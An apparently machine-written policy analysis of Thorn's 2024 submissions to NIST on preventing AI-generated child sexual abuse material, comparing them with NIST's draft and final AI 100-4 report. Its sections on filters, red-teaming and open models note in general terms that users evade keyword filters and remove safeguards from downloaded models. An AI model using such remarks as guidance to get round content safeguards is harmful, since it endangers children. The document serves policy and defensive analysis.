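# Thorn's 2024 comments to NIST on AI-generated child sexual abuse material (NIST AI 100-4)

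## What did NIST's draft say about AI-generated child sexual abuse material?

Thorn is a US nonprofit that works to protect children from sexual abuse online. It does research, advises technology companies and supplies them with software for finding abuse images. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and technical standards. Thorn advised NIST on its report AI 100-4 twice in 2024, on 1 February, before a draft existed, and on 16 May, in response to the draft. The report is about "synthetic content", meaning images, video, audio and text that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. Most of it deals with distinguishing synthetic content from authentic content. Its fifth chapter surveys ways to keep AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material and to limit the damage when they do.

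### Origin and legal status

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 created the assignment. Section 4.5 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days, until late June 2024, to report to the White House on existing and possible standards and tools for six purposes. Most concern labeling, tracing, detection and testing. One is "preventing generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material" or intimate imagery of real people without their consent.

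NIST (2023) issued a request for information on 21 December 2023, asking for "specific and actionable" advice on both closed and open-source models by 2 February 2024. Thorn replied a day before the deadline. NIST released the draft, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), on 29 April, and comments were due by 2 June (NIST, 2024). NIST's web page lists about four dozen submissions on the draft, with Thorn's among the earlier ones. According to NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), the Secretary's memo to the White House was done by October, but staff were still finishing the detailed report. NIST published the final version on 20 November 2024.

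AI 100-4 is the report that the executive order called for, and it imposes no duties on anyone. The fact sheet for the November release, NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, describes the contents as "voluntary approaches". The final version, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), keeps the draft's warning that no technique in it is a comprehensive solution on its own. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, that the draft was "a really nice compendium" of what people were trying. That description fits AI 100-4 better than "groundbreaking AI standard", the phrase used in Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025). The Trump administration has since rescinded the executive order, as the law firm Paul Hastings notes.

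### The material and the harm it does

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of sexually explicit conduct involving a minor. The glossary in NIST's draft spells out the abbreviation but doesn't define it. *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, Thorn's February submission, defines the AI-generated kind, which NIST's draft called "synthetic CSAM", to include everything from a wholly generated picture to generated elements added to an existing one. The same chapter of the draft also covers non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual pictures of people who did not agree to the pictures being made or distributed. The two raise similar technical problems, with the large difference that whether a picture is NCII depends on consent, which usually can't be determined from the picture itself.

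In the February submission, Thorn described four ways in which generative AI harms children. First, it makes victims harder to find, because investigators must sort real images from generated ones. They already had many files to review. Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports, contained over 100 million files in 2023, according to Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Second, it creates new victims and harms old ones again, since offenders can sexualize an ordinary photograph of a child or make new images of a known survivor. Some of these offenders are other children, bullying classmates. Third, Thorn argued that AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) feeds demand for more, and fourth, that text models can give abusers practical advice. The demand argument has the weakest support.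 Thorn cited a study to link such material with hands-on offending, but the study is a qualitative analysis of press coverage, which cannot show that one leads to the other. Thorn described the prevalence of AI-generated CSAM as "small, but growing".

NIST's draft took up much of this, though chapter 5 covers only imagery and not the advice that text models might give. NIST also made its own point that synthetic CSAM "is harmful at its creation" when it depicts or seems to depict a real child, whereas disinformation does its harm by spreading. It added that even images of invented children help to normalize violence against children. If that is right, a safeguard that prevents an image from being made is worth much more than one that acts afterwards.

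### Filtering the training data

Image generators learn from very large collections of pictures, and NIST said that abuse images in the training data make a model more likely to produce more of them. To remove these images before training, a developer can train a classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) on vetted examples, test it on large datasets, then run it over the training data and delete whatever it flags. The developer can also skip websites known to host such material, or train only on licensed and public-domain pictures. NIST thought this last option was expensive and might be insufficient for larger models.

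The draft's example of this problem is LAION-5B, a public dataset that the nonprofit LAION compiled by crawling the web. It contains captions and, as Fortune (2023) reported, more than 5 billion links to online images, but not the images themselves. Developers used it to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion. LAION had tried to filter out explicit and harmful content, but in December 2023 a Stanford study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organizations validated 1,008, according to 404 Media.

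Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers searched for abuse images without viewing them, mainly by comparing hashes, short codes computed from files, with those of known abuse images. Hash matching finds only images that someone has already cataloged, so the true number may well be higher. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that more than 2,000 links had been deleted. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reported that a cleaned version is online again. Cleaning the dataset does not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on it.

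The filters struggle partly because the suspected images are so rare, at fewer than one in a million. A classifier that caught every one of them but wrongly flagged just one harmless picture in a thousand would raise about 5 million false alarms over 5 billion pictures, and well under 0.1% of its flags would be correct. A developer could perhaps do without 5 million pictures, but nobody could check them all by hand to decide which to report to the authorities.

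NIST acknowledged that human review and automated filters, even combined, do not catch all harmful and illegal content. Human labelers disagree with one another and have biases. The draft cites a study in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age, a bias that matters a great deal if a labeler has to judge who is a child. Training a good classifier also requires real examples of child sexual abuse material, which are generally illegal to possess. NIST mentioned "a few exceptions" but did not elaborate.

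In its draft, NIST warned that a model could use what it learns about children's bodies from harmless photographs, such as one of a toddler in a bathing suit on a beach, to produce synthetic CSAM. A dataset may therefore be unsafe even if it contains no abuse images. Removing all harmless photographs like this one would make the model worse at generating beach scenes, and the draft gives no rule for how many to remove.

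### Filtering prompts and outputs

The next two safeguards act when someone uses the finished model. A prompt filter checks the user's request. The crude version is a list of forbidden words, which NIST called "a blunt instrument". It checks only whether a request contains a listed word, and many words also have innocent meanings. The better version is a text classifier that scores how likely a request is to be seeking prohibited content, and someone must choose the score at which the system refuses. NIST asked, but did not answer, whether a CSAM classifier should block at a confidence as low as 60%, which would stop more prohibited requests but also turn away more legitimate users. It acknowledged that determined users get around keyword lists, and that this is easy on open-source models.

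An output filter checks the generated image instead of the prompt. A classifier scores each image before the user sees it, and the system withholds any that score above a set level (0.9 in the draft's example). This can catch what a prompt filter missed. But the classifier recognizes only the kinds of content developers trained it on, so it detects plain nudity better than new or ambiguous forms of abuse, and they must keep updating it as abuse changes. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well prompt and output filters work because, according to NIST, developers had published nothing about how they train them or what the filters block.

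NIST also wrote that output filters cannot entirely prevent harmful images if the training data contains such material. Preventing them entirely would therefore depend on keeping that material out of the training data, but NIST had conceded a few pages earlier that filtering training data fails.

### Hashes and provenance data

If specialists confirm that a generated image is CSAM, they can help stop its spread by computing a code called a hash from the image and sharing it with platforms, which compare it with the hashes of newly uploaded files. A cryptographic hash changes completely when a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash stays nearly the same when someone compresses or recolors the image. The platform measures the distance between two perceptual hashes, for instance by counting the positions at which they differ, and treats a small distance as a match.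 Raising the cutoff for a match catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

NIST acknowledged that hashing may not prevent the harm and can only reduce further exposure. Reviewers must still look at the images to label them, which harms their mental health. There was also no common scheme for recording whether an image is wholly generated or an altered photograph, or whether it shows a minor. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had begun hashing synthetic CSAM, but coordination among AI developers, platforms and police was at an early stage. Perceptual hashes also carry a privacy risk, since someone who obtains a hash may be able to infer something about the original image.

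Provenance data are watermarks or metadata that record where a piece of content came from. They are the main subject of most of AI 100-4, but they look rather weak in chapter 5. NIST suggested that offenders might avoid tools that mark their output, that a mark could quickly refute a claim that an image is real, and that marks would help investigators sort their caseload. It then noted that most offenders use open-source tools, from which they can easily remove safeguards. Marking would therefore catch mostly careless offenders. NIST also noted that there was little evidence that labels reduce the harm. A victim suffers the humiliation whether or not the picture carries a label.

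### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is structured testing of a system to find its flaws. Here, a developer tries the kinds of requests that abusers are known to make and checks whether the model complies before releasing it. NIST wrote that no standardized procedure existed and that a uniform protocol would help. It added that testers who work from known requests will miss new ones, and that testing cannot make up for bad training data.

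The draft's red-teaming pages do not mention the legal risk to testers, which Thorn had raised in February. A tester who succeeds in getting a model to generate this material has produced an image that may be illegal. NIST pointed out in the draft's pages on hashing that the explicit depiction of minors is a felony.

### What NIST asked commenters

On the draft's opening pages, NIST invited comments on safeguards against synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery "beyond what is included in the report". It also wanted further studies of how well the safeguards work, "including their application in open versus closed models".

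The second request concerns the chapter's largest gap. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can check every prompt and picture, but anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run it privately with the filters switched off. Much of the abuse comes from open models. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) dates the sharp increase in misuse to the release of open-source image generators in 2021–2022, and Stanford Internet Observatory's *Generative ML and CSAM*, written jointly with Thorn, also points to advances in open-source models.

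The draft acknowledges this in scattered remarks but never examines which of the six safeguards still work after a user downloads the model. Prompt and output filters mostly do not, and neither do watermarks that a user can disable. Hashing works on images from any model, but it comes too late to prevent the harm that NIST says occurs when the image is created. That leaves clean training data and testing before release. Thorn's February submission had already marked 12 of its 13 proposals as suited to closed models, open models or both; the other concerns search engines.

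## What did Thorn ask NIST to include?

NIST lists a comment from Thorn on the draft, received on 16 May 2024, but searches by title, author and docket number did not find its text. This section therefore takes Thorn's requests from two earlier documents, the submission of 1 February 2024 and the April 2024 paper *Safety by Design for Generative AI*. Thorn may have added or dropped requests in its May comment.

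In a cover e-mail, Rebecca Portnoff (2024), Thorn's vice president of data science, described the February submission as a joint comment with All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology nonprofit. The two organizations had run a working group with leading generative AI companies since July 2023. The group was still finishing its April paper, and the submission included 13 of the paper's measures in advance. The finished paper has 23 measures. The additions include warning messages for people who try to solicit CSAM and a label for AI-generated files in reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

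All 13 measures are actions for companies to take. Thorn did not ask NIST to write a test or set a pass mark, so it was implicitly asking NIST to recommend those actions.

Companies helped write the practices they were to follow. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) lists co-authors from Amazon's AWS AI, Civitai, Hugging Face, Inflection, Metaphysic, Stability AI and Teleperformance. Ten companies committed to the paper's principles at launch: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined later. Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing models, co-wrote the paper but is not on the list. The principles are also much looser than the measures. For example, "responsibly host your models" largely leaves each company to decide what responsible hosting requires.

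### The thirteen measures

Thorn grouped the measures by stage, following Safety by Design, the idea that companies should build in safeguards from the start and maintain them. It also labeled each measure with the kinds of company it applies to. Developers build models, hosting platforms (which Thorn calls "AI providers") make models available for download or use, and data hosts do the same for datasets.

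| Stage | Measure | Who should act | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | Avoid data sources with a known risk of abuse material | Developers | Closed and open |
| Develop | Find, remove and report CSAM in training data | Developers, data hosts | Closed and open |
| Develop | Keep depictions of children apart from adult sexual content in training data | Developers, data hosts | Closed and open |
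| Develop | Red-team repeatedly | Developers | Closed and open |
| Develop | Include provenance data by default | Developers | Closed and open |
| Deploy | Scan inputs and outputs | Developers, hosting platforms | Closed |
| Deploy | Assess models before hosting them | Hosting platforms | Closed and open |
| Deploy | Let users report abusive content and models | Developers, hosting platforms | Closed and open |
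| Deploy | Enforce child safety policies | Developers | Closed |
| Maintain | Remove known models built to create AI-generated CSAM | Hosting platforms, social platforms, search engines | Open |
| Maintain | Assess models already hosted | Developers, hosting platforms | Open |
| Maintain | Delist services that "nudify" pictures of children | Search engines | Not specified |
| Maintain | Keep the safeguards up to date | All of the above | Closed and open |

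Ten of the 13 measures apply to open models. Scanning and enforcement do not, because they require a company that can see how people use the model. Thorn partly addressed this gap by proposing duties for the businesses through which people find and download open models. A hosting platform, for example, can decline to distribute a model even though it cannot see what people do with it at home.

Thorn wanted developers of open models to build provenance marks into the generation process so that they would be harder to disable. It also wanted hotlines and police to be able to read the marks. Thorn said enforcement applies to models as well as users. A company might suspend a user's account, and it might also add a rule to its filter after a request has produced abusive output.

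### Keeping children and adult sexual content apart

Thorn asked developers not to include pictures, videos or recordings of children in any training dataset that contains adult sexual content, because models can combine concepts that appeared only separately in their training data. This ability is called compositional generalization. For example, an image generator trained on many pictures of dogs and many pictures of hats can usually draw a dog in a hat. Removing CSAM from the training data is therefore not enough, since the model can still learn each concept from legal pictures and combine them.

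*Position* (Kale, Portnoff et al., 2026), a paper by researchers at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, demonstrated the effect with a harmless pair of concepts. The researchers trained image generators on faces with blonde hair and faces with eyeglasses, but none with both. With enough training examples, the models still produced blonde faces with eyeglasses.

Thorn's February reading list includes *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa et al., 2023), which studied how the ability to combine concepts develops in a simple synthetic setting. It found that the ability emerges suddenly, because progress on the separate concepts multiplies. If a model gets each of two concepts right 30% of the time, independently of the other, it will get both right in about 9% of its pictures. At 90% for each, it will get both right in 81%. A developer who finds that a half-trained model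 cannot combine two concepts has therefore learned rather little about whether the finished model can.

Thorn recommends that developers leave one of the parts out of their training data. For models that make people look younger, that part should be adult sexual content. For other models, developers can choose which part to leave out. In February, Thorn described the objective as "eliminating the possibility" of such combinations, though it asked only for "best efforts".

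In April, Thorn and All Tech Is Human limited the measure to open models. They gave no reason, but a company that runs a closed model can also guard against misuse by filtering prompts and outputs. They allowed exceptions even for open models. Their suggested questions for a model card, a short document describing a model, include whether the data mixes adult and child imagery and, if so, why.

It is doubtful that the measure works where the April paper kept it. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the version in which the developer removes pictures of children. They compared more than 20 automated methods of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best found 94% of them, which would leave millions undetected in a dataset of billions. They then trained models on filtered data and tested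 whether the models could produce a child wearing glasses, as a substitute for CSAM, which is illegal to generate. Filtering made this only slightly harder, although the children in the generated pictures looked at least six years older. They concluded that current filtering gives closed models limited protection and open models none. Even a perfect filter did not protect an open model, because anyone with the weights can train it further.

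The April paper kept the measure for the models on which this test found no benefit and dropped it for those on which the test found a little. The test has some limits, however. A picture of a child wearing glasses is much simpler than actual abuse material, and the researchers could not check whether their result carries over. They tested filtering on its own, whereas a company would normally combine it with other safeguards. They also did not test removing adult content instead, which they thought harder because "sexually explicit conduct" is difficult to define. They noted that earlier models trained without the most explicit pictures could still produce explicit ones.

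The test also concerns deliberate misuse. Separation might still help with Thorn's other, more modest aim of stopping models from accidentally producing abuse images in response to innocent requests.

### Red-teaming that feeds back into training

Many developers test a model shortly before release, when changing it is expensive. Thorn wanted them to test throughout development and to repeat the tests as the model became more capable. If a query produced abusive material, the developer should use that finding to train the model further until it "no longer has the capabilities" to produce that material from the same query. Thorn also wanted the tests to cover child sexual exploitation material (CSEM), its wider category that includes CSAM and material such as grooming messages and sextortion threats, so the measure applies to text models too.

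The pass criterion is weak because it concerns only the query that caused the problem. A developer can fix the model's response to that query and leave the underlying ability largely intact. Thorn and All Tech Is Human then softened the criterion in April. The new version of the model need only be "less able" to produce the material, and an updated model needs retesting only if its relevant capabilities have measurably increased. They also suggested trying new queries alongside known ones, which would help. But Kale and colleagues warn that red-teamers' queries may not resemble what offenders do, and most organizations have no access to data on that.

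### Testing without producing illegal images

Because of the legal risk to testers, Thorn advised companies to consult lawyers and, in its footnotes, offered two ways to test indirectly.

Thorn called one of them "propensity testing". The tester checks whether the model can produce adult sexual content, including content that depicts a specific person, and separately whether it can produce depictions of children, realistic or otherwise. The tester then measures how well the model combines concepts in general, for example by using harmless pairs such as hair color and eyeglasses. If all the results are high, Thorn reasoned, the model may well be able to produce AI-generated CSAM. It added that when and how models combine concepts is still an open research question.

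This test is probably better at identifying lower-risk models than at ranking models by risk. If a model cannot depict sexual content at all, the tester has good reason to worry less about it. But capable image generators trained on unfiltered web data will tend to score high on everything, so the test does not show which of them is more dangerous. There is also no agreed score at which a developer should stop.

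Thorn's other suggestion is to feed the generator's output straight into a classifier that recognizes CSAM and returns only a score, so the system never renders a picture for anyone to see. This directly measures the generator's ability to produce CSAM instead of inferring it from the parts, and it spares the tester from viewing the material. However, it requires a classifier that performs well on AI-generated CSAM, and few organizations are allowed to train one on real examples. Thorn did not say whether output that exists only inside a computer legally counts as generated.

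Two years later, Kale and colleagues still listed "image-free auditing" among what researchers should develop, and said that existing ways to find out whether a model was trained on CSAM rely on prompting the model for it. The footnotes were a sensible starting point for NIST, but not yet a procedure it could standardize.

### Assessing models before hosting them

Thorn's most demanding request was that hosting platforms assess every model before making it available. It divided models into these categories:

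- **Category 1:** the model cannot generate AI-generated CSAM.
- **Category 2a:** it can, when a user explicitly asks.
- **Category 2b:** it does so inadvertently, without an explicit request.
- **Category 2c:** someone has optimized it for that purpose.

Suppose a platform receives four image models. One was trained only on pictures of furniture and cannot generate images of people. It belongs in category 1, and the platform can offer it for download.

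Another is a general-purpose generator that produces abusive images if a user asks for them, which puts it in 2a. The platform should withhold it until the developer has retrained or edited it. If that is impractical, the platform may offer "hosted generation", in which users run the model on the platform's computers but cannot download the weights. The platform can then filter users' prompts and the model's outputs.

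The third model falls in category 2b. Its developer intended it for adult content, but it sometimes depicts people who look underage when the user hasn't asked for that. Thorn recommended the same treatment as for 2a, even though here a user with no bad intent may end up with an illegal image.

The last model, which an offender has trained on abuse images, belongs in 2c. The platform should refuse it, with no option of hosted generation, and remove it if it is already there. Thorn keeps a list of the cryptographic hashes of known category 2 models and offered to share it. A platform can use the list to recognize an exact copy of a known model without running it, but not an altered copy or a new model.

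The measure is attractive because it applies where one company's decision affects everyone who might download the model. But category 1 is hard to establish for any model that can draw people. Thorn and All Tech Is Human offered test prompts that can show that a model belongs in category 2, but warned that the prompts cannot rule this out. Creţu and colleagues note more generally that nobody can test every possible input. In practice, "category 1" would often mean only that a tester had found nothing.

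Category 2a is also very broad. It covers any model that can produce the material on request, whatever its developer intended, and may include many general-purpose open models. A platform that strictly followed the February text would have to stop offering those models for download. Supporters of open models would object that this punishes all users for the conduct of a few, and that offenders would keep the copies they already have. Thorn's categories do not really address these objections, although hosted generation would preserve some legitimate use.

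The February submission also did not explain how a platform could assess the thousands of models, apps and services that, according to Kale and colleagues, people create and upload every day. The April paper recommends that platforms hosting other people's models, where they cannot feasibly assess a model directly, require its developer to complete the child safety section of a model card and base their decision on the answers. This takes far less work and may catch careless developers, but it depends on honest answers, and someone who has built a category 2c model has a strong incentive to lie. In their summary of *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues add that an honestly completed card can help offenders find models with weak safeguards.

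For the longer term, Thorn and All Tech Is Human wanted platforms to build automated assessments with organizations such as NIST, which they thought were well placed to provide standard tools. This is closer to a request to NIST itself than anything in the February list.

### Costs, objections and Thorn's own interest

The April paper is fairly open about the downsides of its measures, including the risk that heavy filtering of training data could make models worse at unrelated tasks. It suggests exploring techniques such as dataset transparency and "bootstrapped learning", but this answer is thin, since publishing what a dataset contains does not restore an ability the model has lost. Creţu and colleagues later observed such losses. The filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds on one of their two datasets, and filtered models drew older-looking mothers on both.

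Automated detection can also be biased. The paper gives the example of a tool that finds abuse images of light-skinned children more readily than those of dark-skinned children, and advises companies to measure performance across all demographic groups. That is good advice, but it requires labeled abuse images of children from every group, which most companies may not have. The paper also notes that cultures differ in what they consider acceptable, and tells companies to learn the context and ask their lawyers.

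A false alarm can also lead to an innocent person being reported to the authorities, so the paper recommends human review and a way to appeal. It warns that reviewing this material can cause lasting trauma, and recommends training and psychological support for reviewers. Each extra human check means another person has to look at the pictures, and the paper leaves each company to decide how to weigh that harm against the risk of false reports.

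Kale and colleagues also consider a more basic objection, that education, support for victims, better criminal law and liability for platforms would do more than technical safeguards, and that new safeguards could create a false impression that technology can solve the problem. They reply that policy must go together with technical work and draw on it. This seems right, but it does not settle how to divide the money. The opposite objection is that companies need no new methods and should just apply the existing ones consistently. Kale and colleagues answer that the legal limits on handling CSAM rule out many standard methods, so new ones are sometimes necessary. Still, much of the February list consists of existing methods, such as avoiding known bad sources, scanning data for known files and delisting "nudifying" services, which require willingness more than research.

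Thorn also has a commercial interest in some of its recommendations. It sells AI companies a detection product, Safer, and consulting. In its marketing material, Thorn quotes a client praising the "invaluable insights" from three months of red-teaming. The April paper lists Safer among 12 resources for finding abuse material in training data, and Thorn as one of only two suppliers of red-teaming. The paper includes a statement that a listing is not an endorsement, and it also lists competing products from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

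Thorn would probably gain business if NIST recommended scanning training data or red-teaming, but little if NIST recommended that search engines delist abusive services. This doesn't make Thorn's advice wrong. Its practical experience is a good reason for NIST to listen, and few organizations know as much about how offenders use these models. But because of its commercial interest, Thorn's claims for scanning and red-teaming need support from people who don't sell those services.

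## How much of what Thorn asked for is in the final report?

NIST rewrote chapter 5 between April and November 2024. In the final version, NIST agrees with Thorn more about why abuse imagery is hard to prevent than about what companies should do. Of the 13 measures in Thorn's February submission, NIST describes six at least in part, presents three as topics for future research and leaves out four. AI 100-4 is a survey of techniques, so when NIST describes a measure, it isn't telling anyone to adopt it.

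The table compares both versions with the February submission. Two extra rows cover Thorn's requests to test models indirectly and to include text as well as imagery, which it made within other measures.

| Thorn's request | Draft, April 2024 | Final, November 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid risky data sources | Filter out websites known to host abuse material | Same, plus lists of malicious links | Already in the draft |
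| Find, remove and report CSAM in training data | Classifiers find and remove it | Same, with nothing on reporting it | Partly in the draft |
| Keep children apart from adult sexual content in training data | Warning that harmless photographs of children can contribute | Explanation of how models combine concepts, but no separation | Problem accepted, remedy missing |
| Red-team repeatedly and retrain | Test before deployment | Test throughout development and use the findings in later versions | Closer to Thorn |
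| Test indirectly | Absent | One of Thorn's two methods | Closer to Thorn |
| Include provenance data by default | Possible benefits and many doubts | Same, with new doubts | Discussed, not recommended |
| Scan inputs and outputs | Prompts and generated images | Also images that users supply | Closer to Thorn |
| Assess models before hosting them | Absent | Research on automated assessments | Research topic only |
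| Let users report abusive content and models | User feedback in general | User feedback in general | Missing |
| Enforce child safety policies | Absent | Absent | Missing |
| Remove known models built to create AI-generated CSAM | Absent | Research on shared lists of such models | Research topic only |
| Assess models already hosted | Absent | Research on automated assessments | Research topic only |
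| Delist "nudifying" services | Absent | Absent | Missing |
| Keep safeguards up to date | Output filters | Input and output filters | Partly in the draft |
| Cover text, such as grooming messages | Imagery only | Imagery only | Missing |

### Where NIST moved toward Thorn

The most visible change is in the terminology. NIST changed "synthetic CSAM" in the draft to "AI-generated CSAM" (AIG-CSAM) in chapter 5 of the final report, and explained in a footnote that the new term is more specific and that practitioners have adopted it. Thorn had used the abbreviation AIG-CSAM throughout its February submission. The older term remains in chapters 1, 2 and 6.

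A more important change concerns training data. In the draft, NIST's only explanation for the risk from harmless photographs of children was that models base their outputs on their training data. In the final report, NIST gives the same reason as Thorn, that models can combine concepts they learned separately, and calls this "compositional generation". NIST concludes that filtering out CSAM "may be insufficient" and adds that compositional generation also endangers adults who appear only fully clothed in the training data.

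This new passage changes the chapter's argument. In the draft, NIST relied heavily on clean data and warned that later safeguards may not suffice if the data is "polluted". NIST dropped that warning, and the similar one about output filters, from chapter 5 of the final report. This is an improvement, because the new passage means that even a perfect CSAM filter would not be enough.

In the draft, NIST recommended that developers red-team a model before deploying it. In the final report, it also recommends testing "across the development process" and wants developers to ensure that queries that produced abusive content do not do so in future versions. The new recommendation is close to Thorn's request and has the same weak pass criterion. NIST also acknowledges that smaller developers may not be able to afford the work and that testers may break the law if they generate CSAM, neither of which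 it had raised in the draft's red-teaming pages.

To avoid the legal problem, NIST suggests what is essentially Thorn's propensity testing, which infers the risk from whether a model can depict adult sexual content, depict children and combine concepts. NIST repeats Thorn's caveat that this is still being researched. It does not mention Thorn's other suggestion, to score the output with a classifier without displaying it. In July 2026, a WebWire press release, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, announced a technique for auditing models without prompting them for illegal outputs.

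The list of research needs at the end of the chapter grew from five topics to nine. One new topic is "automated and scalable assessments" of whether models can generate CSAM or nonconsensual intimate imagery. Thorn and All Tech Is Human had proposed in April that platforms develop such assessments with organizations like NIST. Another is a shared database of hashes of abusive images, along with web addresses or other identifiers of models built to make them. NIST wants social media platforms, search engines and model-hosting platforms to use it to remove the images and the models. Thorn had recommended that the same three kinds of company remove abusive models.

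Platforms can already compare their files with Thorn's existing list of hashes, so calling this a research topic rather understates what they can do.

NIST made smaller changes to the filtering sections. In the draft, it described input filters as text classifiers that read prompts. In the final report, NIST also describes classifiers for images that users submit, which is closer to Thorn's request that companies scan inputs for CSAM. NIST also mentions warning messages that could redirect people who look for CSAM.

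NIST became more doubtful about provenance data. It added that offenders could put an "AI-generated" mark on real abuse images so that police are less likely to investigate them. It also wrote that marks will remain fairly easy to remove unless someone can make models "irreversibly output pre-watermarked images". Thorn had asked developers of open models to build the marks into the generation process for much the same reason, but treated this as something they could already start doing.

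### What NIST left out

The report's scope explains most of the omissions. In chapter 1, NIST limits AI 100-4 to technical approaches and notes that others, such as regulatory and educational ones, may be important to consider. Suspending accounts, delisting websites and refusing to host a model are company policy decisions, so NIST could leave them out without disagreeing with Thorn.

That explanation doesn't account for the omission of Thorn's proposal to keep children's pictures apart from adult sexual content, because this is a way of preparing training data, like the filtering that NIST describes at length. NIST accepted Thorn's reason for the measure, that models can combine concepts, but concluded only that this ability makes it difficult to decide what human labelers and filters should flag. It may have left the measure out because, as it warns in the same pages, removing too much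 data makes a model worse at harmless tasks. The omission looks defensible in hindsight, because such filtering achieved little when Creţu and colleagues tested it.

The more important omission is assessing models before platforms host them. NIST had asked commenters how safeguards work on open and closed models, and it repeats in the final report that people can easily remove safeguards from freely available models. A hosting platform can act before anyone downloads a model. But in chapter 5, NIST mentions platforms that host AI models only in the research list, and it never sorts the safeguards by whether they work on open models, as Thorn had.

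The report has a similar gap on "nudifying" services. Both versions describe the spread of apps and websites that malicious actors built to make intimate images, but neither proposes a way to make them harder to find. The final version suggests that keyword filters could block terms for undressing people in products that accept uploaded pictures. That might help a company whose general image editor is open to misuse, but the operator of a service built to undress people has no reason to install the filter. The shared database of web addresses that NIST proposes for models might eventually help search engines, but NIST does not mention removing sites from search results.

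NIST also limited the chapter to imagery. The chapter mentions sextortion as a consequence of fake pictures, but it does not discuss models that write grooming messages, which Thorn had included under CSEM, or models that advise abusers, which Thorn had described separately.

Chapters 2 and 5 of the final report omit two statements from the draft: that abuse imagery which depicts or seems to depict a real person is "harmful at its creation", and that images of invented people still help to normalize violence against children. The final report mostly discusses harm to real, identifiable people. Its only remaining clear reason for preventing images of invented children is that large numbers of realistic fakes make real victims harder to find. Thorn's related argument about demand rests on weak evidence, which may be why NIST dropped the point, but NIST heavily rewrote chapter 2 and didn't explain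 the cut.

The final report also drops the phrase "safety-by-design." This is a limited loss for Thorn, because the draft used the phrase only in chapter 6, in a passage about digital rights and access to information, and never to refer to Thorn's program of building in child safety from the start.

A sentence about hashing in the final report is almost certainly missing the word "not." It says that hashing "will prevent all harms" of this material, "but it could reduce" their impact and severity. The second half makes sense only if the first half says "will not." NIST's draft had said that hashing "may not prevent the harms" but could reduce them. Quoting only the first half of the final version would therefore misrepresent NIST's position.

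### Did Thorn cause the changes?

A match between Thorn's comments and the final report shows that they agree, and sometimes that one writer probably read the other's text. It doesn't show when the writer read it or whether someone else had made the same point. NIST doesn't credit any commenter by name for any change, and its acknowledgments name only staff and guest researchers.

Some of Thorn's influence probably predates its May comment. In February, Thorn defined AI-generated CSAM as a picture or video that shows a minor in sexually explicit conduct and whose creation generative AI has "facilitated". NIST used nearly the same description in the draft's pages on hashing, including the word "facilitated". The part about explicit conduct is close to the language of US law, so it could have come from elsewhere, but the part about AI is more distinctive. NIST cut the part about AI from the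 final report. The draft's introduction to chapter 5 also groups the problems under victim identification, re-victimization and prevention, which are similar to Thorn's headings.

The passage on indirect testing is the best evidence that Thorn influenced the final report. NIST gives the same three conditions as Thorn, in the same order, draws the same cautious conclusion and adds the same caveat. To support its explanation of how models combine concepts, NIST also cites *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, a paper on Thorn's February reading list that chapter 5 of the draft did not cite.

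Shared citations are often weak evidence that NIST used Thorn's list. NIST's draft had already cited another paper from the list, on the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which anyone writing about such filters might find. The paper on combining concepts is stronger evidence. It studies simple synthetic images and has nothing to do with abuse, so a search for child safety measures would be unlikely to turn it up.

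NIST had Thorn's list and its footnote on indirect testing for almost three months before it released the draft, but used neither in chapter 5. NIST staff may have gone back to the February submission when they revised the chapter, or Thorn may have repeated the points in May. Another commenter could also have raised them.

NIST may have heard from Georgetown University in June that clean data was not enough. *MDI's Comment on NIST AI 100-4*, from the university's Massive Data Institute, lists Ana-Maria Creţu among the contributors to the institute's comment on the draft. Creţu later led the study of whether filtering out pictures of children prevents models from combining concepts.

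Many of the same people had also written to NIST in February. That submission, *NIST AI Executive Order* (Redmiles, Bargal and colleagues, 2024), advised testing the whole development pipeline, including the filters around a model, not just the finished model. This advice may have contributed to the new red-teaming section, where NIST now often writes "systems" instead of "models". The instruction to stop a query that once produced abusive content from doing so again is closer to Thorn's wording.

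Some of the changes about intimate images of adults more likely came from Redmiles and colleagues than from Thorn. They reported that victims struggle to get such images taken down and sometimes have to file several reports from different accounts. In the final report, NIST mentions the difficulty of removal and calls for research on relieving victims of the burden of proof. Their survey of 315 Americans found broad agreement that making or publicly sharing such images is unacceptable, but much less agreement about seeking them out, so they recommended deterrence messages for people who search for such images.

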